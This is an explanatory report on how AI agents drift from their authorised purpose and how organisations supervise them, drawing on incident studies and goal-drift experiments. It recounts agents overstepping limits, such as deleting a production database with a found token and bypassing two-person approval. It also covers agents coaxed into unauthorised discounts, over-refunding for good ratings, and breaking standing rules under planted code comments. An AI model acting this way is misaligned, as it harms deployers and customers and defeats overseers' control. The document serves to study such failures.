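# Adaptive Oversight of AI Agents and the Risk of Drift from Their Intended Purpose

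## What is an agent's intended purpose, and what counts as drift?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as databases, email or code. Companies now give agents work that support staff, clerks and programmers used to do, and people tend to find new uses for an agent once it is running. Adaptive oversight is supervision whose rules, limits and intensity people revise as the agent's use, the evidence about it and the risks change. Supervisors who never revise the rules block useful work, but if they accept every change as normal, they can miss an agent that has gone beyond what the organisation authorised, whether on its own or because somebody caused it to.

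### Who sets the purpose

Being an agent is a matter of degree. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, define agency as the degree to which a system acts directly in the world to achieve long-term goals, with little human intervention or instruction about how to do so. An image classifier has hardly any agency, while a language model that can plan and book a holiday has considerably more. But agency does not depend on the model alone. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 reported incidents and concluded that much depends on how much work an agent completes between points of human involvement. People choose this amount when they deploy the agent, so the same model on the same task can fail differently in two companies.

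Chan and colleagues use "developer" for whoever builds an agent, "deployer" for whoever operates it and offers it to others, and "user" for whoever gives it instructions. One company may fill more than one of these roles, but often it does not. For example, Microsoft put GPT-4, which OpenAI developed, into its own products.

An agent's intended purpose is the set of tasks, data, tools and limits that an organisation, normally the deployer, has currently authorised for it. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft paper by Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026), ranks company policy as the highest source of that purpose, followed by the agent's role and then the developer's configuration. A lower source may fill in what a higher one leaves open, but it cannot permit what a higher one forbids. If a software vendor ships a shop's agent with a discount feature but the shop's policy rules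 out discounts, then discounts are outside the agent's purpose. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority likewise holds a retailer responsible for its agent's breaches of consumer law even when a third party designed the agent, according to Downes in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, a guide from the consumer group Which?.

This ranking leaves out the user. Copty and colleagues treat a user's request as something to check against the purpose, because the request may be mistaken or hostile. That suits an agent that serves the public, but it fits less well when the user is also the person in charge. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research-group leader who has a secretary agent sort her mail, draft replies and decline meetings. She is entitled to change the agent's purpose by telling it to do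 something else, at least within her institution's rules.

Her purpose will also have gaps. Baum and colleagues think a useful statement of purpose covers the aims of the delegation, the boundaries of what the agent may do, the values to weigh when the rules run out, and the conditions under which the agent must hand the matter back to a human. They do not expect anyone to write all of this down completely in advance, and they want people to revise it as they inspect what the agent has done. (How to write a purpose so that software can check behaviour against it is a subject of its own.)

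### Why permission is wider than purpose

Suppose an online retailer's agent answers customers' questions about their orders and may refund up to £50 when goods arrive damaged or not at all. To issue refunds, it needs a connection to the payment system, which accepts any refund of £50 or less, on any order, for any reason. That connection is the agent's permission, meaning its technical ability to use a tool or a data source. The agent's purpose is narrower than its permission. The payment system would accept a £45 refund to someone who simply regrets buying a lamp, but that refund would be outside the purpose. The system would also accept two £45 refunds for one broken £90 lamp, and these would be outside the purpose too if the retailer set the limit so that a human would handle larger claims.

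The retailer should probably narrow the permission, but a narrower permission would still allow some actions outside the agent's intended purpose. Purpose depends on the reason for an action, and the payment system has no record of whether the lamp was broken. This is why Copty and colleagues call their standard stricter than ordinary access control, which checks only whether the agent may use a tool at all.

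In practice the gap is often much wider than £50. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, ran into a credential mismatch during a routine task in a test environment. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) retells the founder's account, in which the agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the company's production database and its backups. The token gave the agent permission to delete the database, but nobody had given it that purpose. Wang and colleagues describe a similar case at Amazon in 2025. An agent that was supposed to repair a software fault was working with the high-level access of one of the engineers, so it could change the live system without the approval from two people that Amazon normally required. A cloud service in mainland China went down for about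 thirteen hours as a result.

### One agent, four histories

Suppose the retailer's head of customer service, who is entitled to set refund policy, decides that the agent may also give goodwill credits of up to £20 to customers who are annoyed but are owed nothing. She writes the decision down and tells the team. The agent's behaviour changes sharply overnight, but it has not drifted, because its purpose has changed too. This is an approved change, meaning a change in an agent's purpose made by someone entitled to make it.

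An agent's use can change without anyone deciding to change it. Suppose a support worker with a queue of angry customers discovers that the agent will issue a credit if she asks it to. Her colleagues copy her, and this becomes the team's normal practice. It is an accepted but unapproved use, meaning that people treat it as normal although nobody entitled to approve it has done so. It may be a sensible use that management would allow if asked. It is easy to mistake for an approved use because every request comes from an employee with a valid login. In *Position*, a paper that argues for judging agent security by context, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) distinguish identity from authority, since an identified source may still lack the authority to approve the objective it asks for.

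Drift occurs when an agent's behaviour or use moves outside its intended purpose without an approved change. Strictly speaking, the staff habit is therefore drift too, but in how people use the agent. Even if the staff did nothing unusual, the agent itself could begin to over-refund, because customers who get money leave good ratings and the ratings feed back into how it works. Something like this has apparently happened. IBM found a customer-service agent that had begun to approve refunds outside policy after such decisions earned it positive reviews, according to Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news item that relays reporting by CNBC. This drift was unintended, since nobody wanted the result. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

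Unintended drift can be hard to locate in any single action. The secretary agent in Baum and colleagues declines meetings over a week, each time for a good local reason, such as a taken slot or a peripheral topic. The refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students ask at short notice, and the group leader would be appalled by the pattern. Under the definition in Copty and colleagues, a run of the agent drifts when at least one action in it conflicts with the recorded purpose, but no single refusal does. The definition covers this pattern only if the record includes something about totals or proportions, and if whoever applies it looks at the history as well as the current action. Similarly, the retailer's agent could issue a month of £15 refunds that are individually defensible but add up to three times the usual sum.

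In the last version, a fraudster talks the agent into giving credits that the policy forbids. This is malicious drift, which someone causes deliberately to obtain a forbidden result. Whether an agent can itself be that someone is disputed. Championat's *В Великобритании покупатель обманул чат-бота ИИ в магазине и получил скидку 80%*, a short item on a Russian site, reports a British shop owner's story of this kind. He said his chatbot only answered questions and had no power to give discounts. A customer spent an hour praising its arithmetic and steering the talk to percentages, until it invented a code for 25% off, which later became 80%, on an order of £8,000. The owner cancelled the order by hand. Nobody seems to have verified the story. If it is true, it also shows that an agent can drift from its purpose without excess permissions, since it can promise a discount in a chat window without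 access to the payment system.

Not every fraud against an agent is malicious drift. Copty and colleagues count only what the agent does in response to an attempt, so an agent that refuses the fraudster has kept to its purpose. Some frauds also succeed without any drift. Modern Retail's *Brands are battling a surge of AI-driven return fraud* describes shoppers who send AI-generated photographs of damage that never happened. If the retailer's policy is to refund on a convincing photograph, an agent that pays out has done what its purpose required, much as a deceived shop assistant would have, and the weakness is in the policy.

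### The same line in the log

All four histories can leave the same record of a £20 credit, with the reason "goodwill", on an order that arrived on time and intact. The differences between the histories lie outside that record.

| What lies behind the £20 credit | Where the evidence would be | Name |
|---|---|---|
| The head of customer service allowed goodwill credits | A dated decision by someone entitled to make it | Approved change |
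| Staff fell into the habit and nobody objected | Staff messages and routines, with no decision behind them | Accepted but unapproved use |
| Good ratings pulled the agent towards generosity | The ratings, and the pattern across many refunds | Unintended drift |
| A fraudster coaxed the agent | The conversation before the credit | Malicious drift |

The content of an action is a clue to whether an agent has drifted, but it cannot settle the question, and this is true beyond the invented retailer. In Siu and colleagues' paper, one author went through all 45 attack tasks in AgentDojo and WASP, two test suites in which planted instructions are meant to divert an agent, and for every task found a routine situation in which a legitimate user would want the same action. Moving $30,000 in transfers of under $10,000 looks like money laundering, but it is also how somebody might get a house deposit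 past a daily transfer limit. A single author wrote these scenarios, and some are a stretch, such as forwarding a login code to a "trusted partner". They show that an innocent explanation is possible, which is enough to support the point, but not how likely it is.

Novelty doesn't reliably separate drift from legitimate change either. The approved credits are legitimate even though they break suddenly with everything the agent did before. The staff habit may be a year old and look ordinary in the data, but nobody has approved it. Whether new behaviour counts as drift depends on whether someone entitled to change the agent's purpose has done so. In their formal definition, Copty and colleagues assume that the policies and configurations behind the recorded purpose are authentic, and then ask whether behaviour matches that purpose. So if the head of customer service approves goodwill credits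 and nobody updates the record, a monitor that works as designed will report drift.

The technical literature also uses "drift" in other ways. *AgenticOS* (2026), a design for an operating system for agents, uses "intent drift" for a mismatch between an agent's declared purpose and what its code is really for, as when a supposed data-analysis tool scans the network. Such an agent may have been outside its declared purpose from the start, rather than moving away from it over time.

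### Refinement within a task

An agent that did only what its instructions listed would be useless, so it must be allowed to widen its task to some extent. Siu and colleagues distinguish refining a task from drifting by whether the agent is still pursuing the governing objective. In their example, an agent is debugging an authentication bug, a fault in how software checks who is logging in. Updating a related security library refines the task, because the agent is still trying to fix the bug, whereas optimising unrelated database queries is drift.

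That seems right for the two actions they chose, but it depends heavily on what counts as "unrelated". If slow queries are making the logins time out, speeding them up is part of the fix. The library update could alter every other program that relies on the library, and the person who reported the bug may have had no authority to allow that. Siu and colleagues have a separate test for such cases, based on whether each action stays within what the objective authorises. An agent that frees disk space by wiping the production database keeps its objective but fails this test. They accept, however, that telling the two kinds of failure apart requires inferring whether the agent's objective has shifted, which the action alone cannot show.

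Their other example of widening a task seems to rest on a different criterion. A support agent investigating why one user cannot log in can legitimately look up flags on the account, but not decide that the password policy is at fault and rewrite the password rules for other users in the organisation. The rewrite is related to the problem, since it would fix what the agent diagnosed as the cause. It is illegitimate because it reaches other people's accounts and nobody with authority over the policy asked for it. Reach and authority look like a better guide than relatedness, since a determined person can relate almost any action to almost any task. The refund agent that checks the courier's tracking page before it pays is refining its task. If it finds that one courier loses a lot of parcels and starts to refund customers who have not complained, it has taken on a job that somebody else should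 have decided to give it.

Reasonable managers will disagree about some cases in between. Siu and colleagues suggest that when an agent widens its own task, overseers can flag it without stopping it. This at least lets a person judge whether the agent has drifted.

### False alarms and missed drift

Oversight can fail by flagging legitimate behaviour (a false alarm) or by letting through behaviour outside the agent's purpose (a missed drift). With a fixed amount of information, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other.

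Suppose, as an extreme case, that the retailer's agent issues 1,000 goodwill credits, 900 within its purpose and 100 outside it, and that the records are identical in every field the monitor reads. The monitor can then only flag some share of them at random. If it flags 30%, it catches about 30 of the bad credits, misses 70, and holds up about 270 good ones. If it flags 80%, it misses only about 20 bad credits but holds up about 720 good ones. Whatever share the retailer picks, the false-alarm rate and the miss rate add up to 100%.

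In practice, the records of good and bad credits usually differ a little. For example, bad credits may go more often to customers who have claimed before. The monitor can then give each credit a suspicion score and do better than chance, but the scores of good and bad credits overlap. Within that overlap, lowering the threshold catches more bad credits but also flags more good ones. A badly built monitor can reduce both kinds of error by making better use of its data, but one that already uses its data well needs new information to do so.

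Modern Retail reports that when a customer sent the bedding company Boll & Branch suspicious pictures of torn sheets, the service team asked to see the damage on a video call, and the customer never replied. The request produced evidence that a stricter reading of the photographs could not have. However, some honest customers will give up on a refund rather than appear on camera. A video call also would not help with the support team's unapproved credits, because the missing fact there is whether anyone at the retailer with the authority to allow the practice ever did.

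## How do agent use and its supervision change inside organisations?

Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so most measurements of how use and supervision change come from their work. The most detailed are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models as agents. Experienced users let the agent do more without asking permission but interrupted it more often, so it isn't obvious whether their supervision had become better or worse.

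### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic drew on two sources. The first was a sample of 998,481 tool calls (single actions such as running a command or sending a message) from its public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. Anthropic cannot reliably join these calls into sessions, so it could not use them to track how a customer's agent changed over time. The second was Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where it can follow a session from start to finish. For privacy reasons the researchers could not read the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it.

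By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in roughly 20% of sessions, and people with about 750 used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

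The longest turns also became longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without a jump at each new model, so Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the agent more, or given it more ambitious tasks. These extreme turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The median turn hardly changed, staying between 40 and 55 seconds.

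All these figures describe how much freedom users gave the agent. They don't show what each organisation had authorised, so a programmer who turned on auto-approval with her manager's agreement looks the same in the data as one who did it against company rules.

### Better-targeted supervision or declining vigilance?

Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise agents differently rather than less. A new user who approves each step can stop a bad action at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong. Experienced users interrupt more often, which suggests they haven't simply stopped watching. In a survey for *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjusting how much freedom coding agents have, 11 of 21 experienced users preferred to check in at key milestones. But 12 of the 21 worried about losing their understanding of their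 own code, and someone who has lost it may miss problems at a milestone.

A less comfortable interpretation is that people become careless. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect AI systems that have escaped human control, concludes that oversight degrades as agents prove useful. Operators read outputs less critically, lose track of what the agent has done, and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate. The paper draws partly on 14 expert interviews, so this conclusion is an informed judgement, not a measurement.

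The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence against carelessness than it looks, because a fair comparison should also count refused prompts. Suppose that over 100 turns a new user refuses 8 prompts and interrupts 5 times, while an experienced user with auto-approval has no prompts to refuse and interrupts 9 times. The experienced user interrupts nearly twice as often but makes fewer corrections in total, 9 instead of 13. The extra interruptions also may not come from users with auto-approval, because many experienced users' sessions still ran without it.

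The experienced users may also have been keener on agents, and readier to trust them, from the start. Anthropic's comparison covers only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and that everyone starts with approvals by default, so some of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their preferences.

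When assessing drift, the reasons users interrupt an agent matter more than the number of interruptions. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In another 5%, users changed the requirements partway through, so the task changed, perhaps with no record except the conversation. Users seem to have interrupted mostly because they cared whether the code worked. Agents exceeding their authorisation was not among the common reasons, although some cases may have been counted as corrections.

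*SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, gives another reason not to judge supervision by how often people intervene. Users pushed back after about 46% of prompts, and about equally often whether they shared the coding with the agent or left it all to the agent. Yet an automated scanner found about three times as many new security vulnerabilities where the agent wrote everything (0.47 per thousand lines) as where the work was shared (0.15).

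In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked directly for declining vigilance among 400 people who reviewed agents' proposed changes to public software projects over seven months of 2025. They compared each person's earlier reviews with the later ones. Approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on the code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, although the proposed changes did not get smaller. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload best explain this, since reviewers with good grounds to trust the agents would approve more often but look just as closely.

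That argument isn't fully convincing. Reviewers comment mostly when they find a problem, so if the agents' code improved during 2025, approvals would rise and comments would fall even among reviewers who read every line. Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality and accept that they cannot rule this out. It is also unclear how far the finding extends from code to actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that some researchers study code review and others study permission prompts, so there is little evidence on whether careful code reviewers are equally careful when an agent asks permission to act.

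There is good evidence that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience, and that they check less before the agent acts. There isn't yet good evidence on whether they also catch fewer problems. An experiment could test this, for example by planting a few harmless but unauthorised actions in people's sessions and comparing how many new and experienced users notice.

### Authority that outlasts its conditions

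Even an attentive supervisor can overlook access that an agent received long ago for another job. Wang and colleagues sort failures into 12 kinds in their incident study, including "overextension of delegated authority". In these cases, someone hands over access or decisions for one purpose, and these gradually extend to other activities because nobody renews, narrows or withdraws the original grant.

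Wang and colleagues started from 3,754 records in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. They searched for 98 agent products by name, for an "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the titles, which gave them 950 candidates after they removed duplicates. They checked the source reports and dropped 255 that involved no agent, no actual harm, or no failure between an agent and the people around it, which left 695 incidents. They gave each incident every label its reports supported, so the counts for the 12 kinds overlap.

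Overextended authority appears in 44 of the 695 incidents, or about 6%. The agent was leading the work in 28 of these, and a person took part at each step in the other 16. In one incident, Microsoft Copilot kept returning material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. The Amazon agent that took down a cloud service in China also counts, because it inherited the engineer's place in the approval process along with the access. Amazon had already had at least one similar disruption within a few months, according to Wang and colleagues, and it tightened its review rules only after this one.

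These two cases seem to need different remedies. Copilot's access outlasted the conditions that had justified it, and an expiry date might have ended it. The engineer's access was not out of date, but it passed to an agent that nobody had in mind when granting it, and an expiry date would have done little to prevent that.

The 44 cases don't show how common the problem is. Journalists write about dramatic harm, and companies have no reason to announce that an agent used an old permission without causing harm. The search also missed incidents. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records they had set aside and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that roughly 230 are missing in all. None of the 23 needed a new category, so the list of failure types is probably more reliable than the counts.

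In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a survey of 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries, only 21% reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents, while 74% of companies planned to deploy agents within two years. The survey ran in August and September 2025, so its results are about a year old. The 21% is based on leaders' assessments of their own organisations, and it may be too high for companies in general, since Deloitte describes its sample as organisations on the leading edge of AI. Some of the remaining 79% may have had no agents to govern yet, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how many agents were running without proper governance.

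### Function creep

Organisations departed from their own rules long before they had AI agents, and researchers have described several ways this happens. One is "function creep", the expansion of a system beyond its original purposes. The term did not originate with a particular case, and it was already common in writing on surveillance and data when the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that nobody had analysed it. In a typical example from the AI Now Institute, an employer installs a system to control who enters the premises, then uses it to track attendance, and later to check whether workers are wearing face masks.

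*The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines function creep as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. Each step looks like a small extension of what came before, but together the steps produce a different kind of system. People call this creep rather than innovation because they object that something important changed without the debate it deserved.

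An online retailer's agent could easily drift in the same way. It starts by telling customers where their parcels are, then issues refunds, then records which customers often ask for refunds, and finally decides which ones to ban. By then it is judging customers instead of serving them, and staff may never have discussed that change at a meeting.

The concept of function creep fits agents imperfectly, though. Kornweitz, in *function creep*, objects that algorithmic systems are multifunctional by design, so creep is how they normally work. This is especially true of an agent built on a general-purpose language model, which has no narrow function of its own, only the purpose its organisation has given it. Function creep can also result from approved as well as unapproved changes, because the retailer's managers could properly approve every step and still not notice the combined effect.

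### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets, past rubber seals called O-rings. Engineers had first seen damage to these seals in 1981, although the design allowed for none. They studied it, calculated that the seals would still hold with a margin, and classed the risk as acceptable. Similar damage on later flights no longer surprised them, and they compared worse damage with what they had already accepted. The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that the cold would stiffen the seals, but they couldn't prove it to the standard the launch process required, and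 their managers overruled them.

Vaughan found that the engineers and managers mostly followed the rules, although people often use her phrase to mean cutting corners. At each stage they recognised a warning sign, reviewed the evidence and formally accepted the risk, and each acceptance became the starting point for the next review. An organisation could do the same with an agent by formally approving slightly wider limits after every month without an incident. Because each change was approved, none would count as drift, but the agent's purpose could still become dangerous.

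The support workers who hand out credits because their colleagues do are not a close match for Vaughan's case, since nobody reviews their decisions. Agents also leave poorer evidence than the shuttle did. NASA recovered the boosters after most flights and could measure the damage to the seals, but an agent that nearly deletes the wrong file may leave nothing that anyone thinks to examine. A shuttle flew a few times a year, while an agent may repeat an action thousands of times a week, so people could get used to a deviation much faster.

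### Practical drift

In Vaughan's account, organisations change the limits through formal decisions. Scott Snook, an American army officer and organisational researcher, described what happens when work moves away from rules that stay the same. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) is about an accident in April 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq while an Air Force radar plane was monitoring the area. All 26 people on board the helicopters were killed.

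Under the written orders, no aircraft could enter the zone until fighters had swept it. Helicopter crews had long been flying in earlier because their work required it and nothing bad had happened. They also tended to stay on a radio frequency that the fighters did not use inside the zone. Each group had adjusted the rules to suit its own job, and this worked for nearly three years because the groups seldom depended on one another. On the day of the accident they did, and the fighter pilots assumed that everyone else was following the written orders, so they thought any helicopter they met in the zone was unlikely to be friendly. Snook called this slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift".

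On this account, the danger comes less from any one group's habits than from what other groups assume about them. This idea seems useful for thinking about agents. The retailer's finance department may rely on the written rule that every credit compensates for a damaged or missing parcel, and use the credits to decide which courier to drop. If the support team has been using credits to calm customers, finance will penalise a courier for parcels that arrived intact.

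But Snook's crews formed their habits by remembering what had worked. An agent that starts each session afresh has no such memory, so its habits must come from other sources, such as its stored notes, its standing instructions or the people who prompt it. An investigator would have to check all of these. Software can also enforce some rules that written orders cannot. If a payment system blocks payments above £50, staff cannot gradually start exceeding that limit, though their reasons for paying out £45 can still drift.

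### When the agent changes the norms

In all of these accounts, people change how they use a system or follow a rule, but an agent can also change what the people around it regard as normal. Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, explains that managers' rules take effect only as far as they become part of everyday practice. Day to day, people follow conventions, which are patterns of behaviour that a group expects of its members because the patterns have proved useful. Conventions develop through talk, negotiation and feedback, and Herrmann points out that an AI agent can take part in that negotiation.

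Generative AI can slowly shift an organisation's principles, partly because it writes so much of what people read at work. In *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, Bate and Lloyd argue that it changes what counts as a good reason for a decision, because it instantly produces one that sounds confident and professional. They call the result "value drift". In one of their examples, a manager has AI draft feedback for an employee to avoid a hard conversation. The tone becomes smoother, but it gets harder to find the judgement in the feedback or to say who made that judgement. Bate and Lloyd, who teach management at the University of Auckland, offer examples and an analogy with the way social media altered people's sense of privacy, but no measurements.

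The retailer's agent writes a short justification for every credit, such as "goodwill gesture in view of the customer's frustration". Support staff read dozens of these a day and start to give the same reason for credits they issue themselves. New employees learn the job from the case history, which the agent largely wrote. A supervisor who samples twenty credits finds them reasonable, because her sense of a reasonable credit now comes partly from the agent. Automated monitors have the same weakness if their baseline, the record of normal behaviour with which they compare new behaviour, includes recent months.

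Yu and colleagues' data contain a possible sign that reviewers began to expect from people what they were used to getting from agents. In January 2025, reviewers' approval rate was 30.7% for agents' code and 37.8% for human code in the same projects. By June, the rate for agents' code was about 10 percentage points higher than for human code, partly because the rate for human code had fallen to 29.1%. But the people submitting code may also have changed, and Yu and colleagues compared whole groups here, not the same reviewers over time.

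Some changed norms will be improvements. Herrmann thinks the unplanned variations an adaptive system introduces can be a source of innovation, and perhaps the retailer was too reluctant to give refunds before. Bate and Lloyd recommend that organisations periodically review decisions that AI has shaped and make clear who is responsible for the reasoning behind them. The reviewers would need a baseline the agent has not influenced. The retailer could keep a few hundred refund cases that its staff decided before the agent arrived, and ask current staff to decide them again without seeing the original decisions. If they now grant twice as many refunds, their standard has changed, and the head of customer service can decide whether to keep the new one.

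## Why do agents drift, and when is the drift malicious?

An agent can depart from its purpose even when people use it exactly as before. One form of this is goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its original goal during a task. This can happen without anyone intending it. But a customer, an employee or an outsider can also deliberately push an agent off its purpose, and the agent's actions may look the same in both cases.

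### Drift in a simulated investment fund

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran the experiment that later studies of goal drift took as their model. They had a language model manage the portfolio of an imaginary investment firm and gave it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter, the agent saw new prices and could buy and sell stocks. Each stock suited one of the two goals, so the agent's purchases showed which goal it was pursuing.

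In one version, the agent also received messages that favoured the other goal, such as news of more successful rivals and emails from unhappy investors, but no explicit instruction to change its goal. Arike and colleagues measured what they call drift through action by comparing each run with one that had no such messages. An agent that put 80% of its budget into the right stocks without these messages and 60% with them scored 0.2, where 0 means no drift and 1 is the maximum.

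The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs per condition. When the instructions only stated the goal, the models scored 0.51 to 0.93 if the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 if it was low emissions. Telling the agent to completely ignore the other goal removed nearly all of this drift.

Firm instructions worked less well when the agent had to change course. In another version, the agent's lasting goal was to cut emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to stop buying high-emission stocks and sell those it held. Keeping them counted as drift through inaction, which Arike and colleagues measured as the share of the final portfolio still in high-emission stocks, minus the share in an ordinary run. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought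 hardly any high-emission stocks after the switch, but the longer it had pursued profit, the more of its existing ones it kept.

Drift through inaction is easy to miss because there is no new action to inspect. Suppose the retailer tells its agent to set up weekly credits for customers during a courier strike and to end them when the strike ends. If the agent sets up no more credits after the strike but leaves the old ones running, a supervisor who reviews only its new decisions will find nothing wrong.

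When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so losing track of a goal read tens of thousands of words earlier probably wasn't the main cause. They suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own past behaviour, so an agent that has bought for profit for 30 quarters tends to go on doing so. To test this, they replaced the agent's earlier responses with random text, and drift scores rose with the amount of random text. This evidence is only suggestive, because most of the relevant correlations were not statistically significant, and an agent that starts to produce gibberish also gets a high drift score even though it hasn't adopted a rival goal.

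The scores are now out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs of the versions in which the goal changed. The test was already too easy for that model, so Arike and colleagues advised against using it to compare later models.

### Drift inherited from another agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models pass the original test, but many fail when they take over from a model that has already drifted. The researchers tested GPT-4o-mini and five models from 2025, two of them both with and without extended reasoning. Only GPT-4o-mini drifted noticeably over 30 quarters under pressure. The researchers then gave each newer model the full record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had it continue that run for another 10 quarters.

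Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting, and generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and of Claude Sonnet 4.5 typically recognised the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to it consistently. In a harder test, the newer models took over after 32 quarters of a temporary goal and 10 more under GPT-4o-mini, and only GPT-5.1 did so. The others mostly spent new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks, which is another case of drift through inaction. Menon and colleagues scored the portfolio as it stood each quarter, rather than adding up all past purchases, so an agent that recovered could return to a drift score of zero.

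A company could easily recreate these conditions by accident. The retailer might use a cheap model for routine complaints and pass difficult ones to a better model, along with the conversation so far. If the cheap model has been too generous, the better one may continue that way. Tests of the better model on fresh conversations would not reveal this.

How often it would happen is hard to say. All the takeovers in the main test began from a single run of GPT-4o-mini, and the results varied a lot between repetitions. Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, in which the agent had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. There, most models recovered from GPT-4o-mini's drift, possibly because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. (An agent that drifted in this simulation arguably behaved better than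 one that kept to its authorised purpose.)

An agent's history can also stop it from following an approved change. In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its standing instructions to make low emissions the goal, without sending it any message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. So if the head of customer service ends goodwill credits at noon by editing the agent's instructions, an agent in the middle of a long session may keep granting them. A monitor that looks for changes in behaviour would not detect this drift, because the agent would be doing the same thing it did in the morning.

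### Instructions that agents abandon more readily

Whether an agent drifts also depends on what its instructions ask for. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming requests in a row and a standing rule that favoured one value over another. For example, one rule required the agent to export user records in full so that other teams could use them, and the opposite rule required it to anonymise them. Two more pairs of rules set convenience against security and efficiency against security. In half of the experiments, comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. They ran each experiment ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, and checked automatically whether the resulting code broke the rule.

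GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 readily broke the rule to export full records once the comments appealed to privacy, but they hardly ever broke the rule to anonymise. GPT-5 mini committed no violations without the comments and almost always committed them with the comments. When its rule favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, it followed the rule at first but broke it every time by the ninth request. Haiku 4.5 barely drifted in that experiment. Grok Code Fast 1 drifted in the opposite direction on privacy and exported full records against its instructions.

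Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift more easily towards values they already hold strongly, which for most of these models include security and privacy. They acknowledge that the codebases were small, that the rules were somewhat contrived to force a yes-or-no choice, and that they tested only values related to safety. Some of the failures may also have been due to incompetence. Another model, which they used to look for violations the agent had explicitly planned, did not confirm that the violations that occurred without pressure in the convenience experiment were planned.

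It is also debatable whether obeying such a comment was wrong. The comments ranged from a colleague's tip to a supposed compliance notice that immediately banned full exports. If the legal department had really written that notice, the company's purpose might have changed, and an agent that kept exporting full records would have been at fault. The agent had no way to check, but it could have stopped and asked. Its preference for privacy doesn't settle whether obeying was wrong, because according to the standing rule, a data processing agreement covered the exports.

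### Losing the limits but keeping the task

An agent may also drift because the text it is working from no longer includes its rules. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task the software running it replaces older text with a summary. The summary usually records the task and the progress so far, but it may leave out what the agent must not do.

*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu et al., 2026) examined the effect of such omissions in 1,800 simulated runs with five models. In one scenario, an agent was sorting a mailbox and had no authority to delete messages. The researchers varied whether the task was urgent, whether the summary kept the limits, and whether the forbidden action was technically possible. The agent could always finish the task by permitted means. When the limits were missing and the forbidden action was possible, agents overstepped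 in up to 55% of runs. Across ten further kinds of work, they did so in 62% of runs. When the researchers restored the limits, the figure fell to 0%. Urgency had little effect by itself.

Part of this result follows from the design, since agents can take a forbidden action only if it is possible, and they can't be expected to respect a limit they cannot see. The more informative finding is that the agents often failed to infer the limit, even when a safe route was open. Ying and colleagues removed the limits on purpose, so their figures don't measure how often a summary would omit them in practice.

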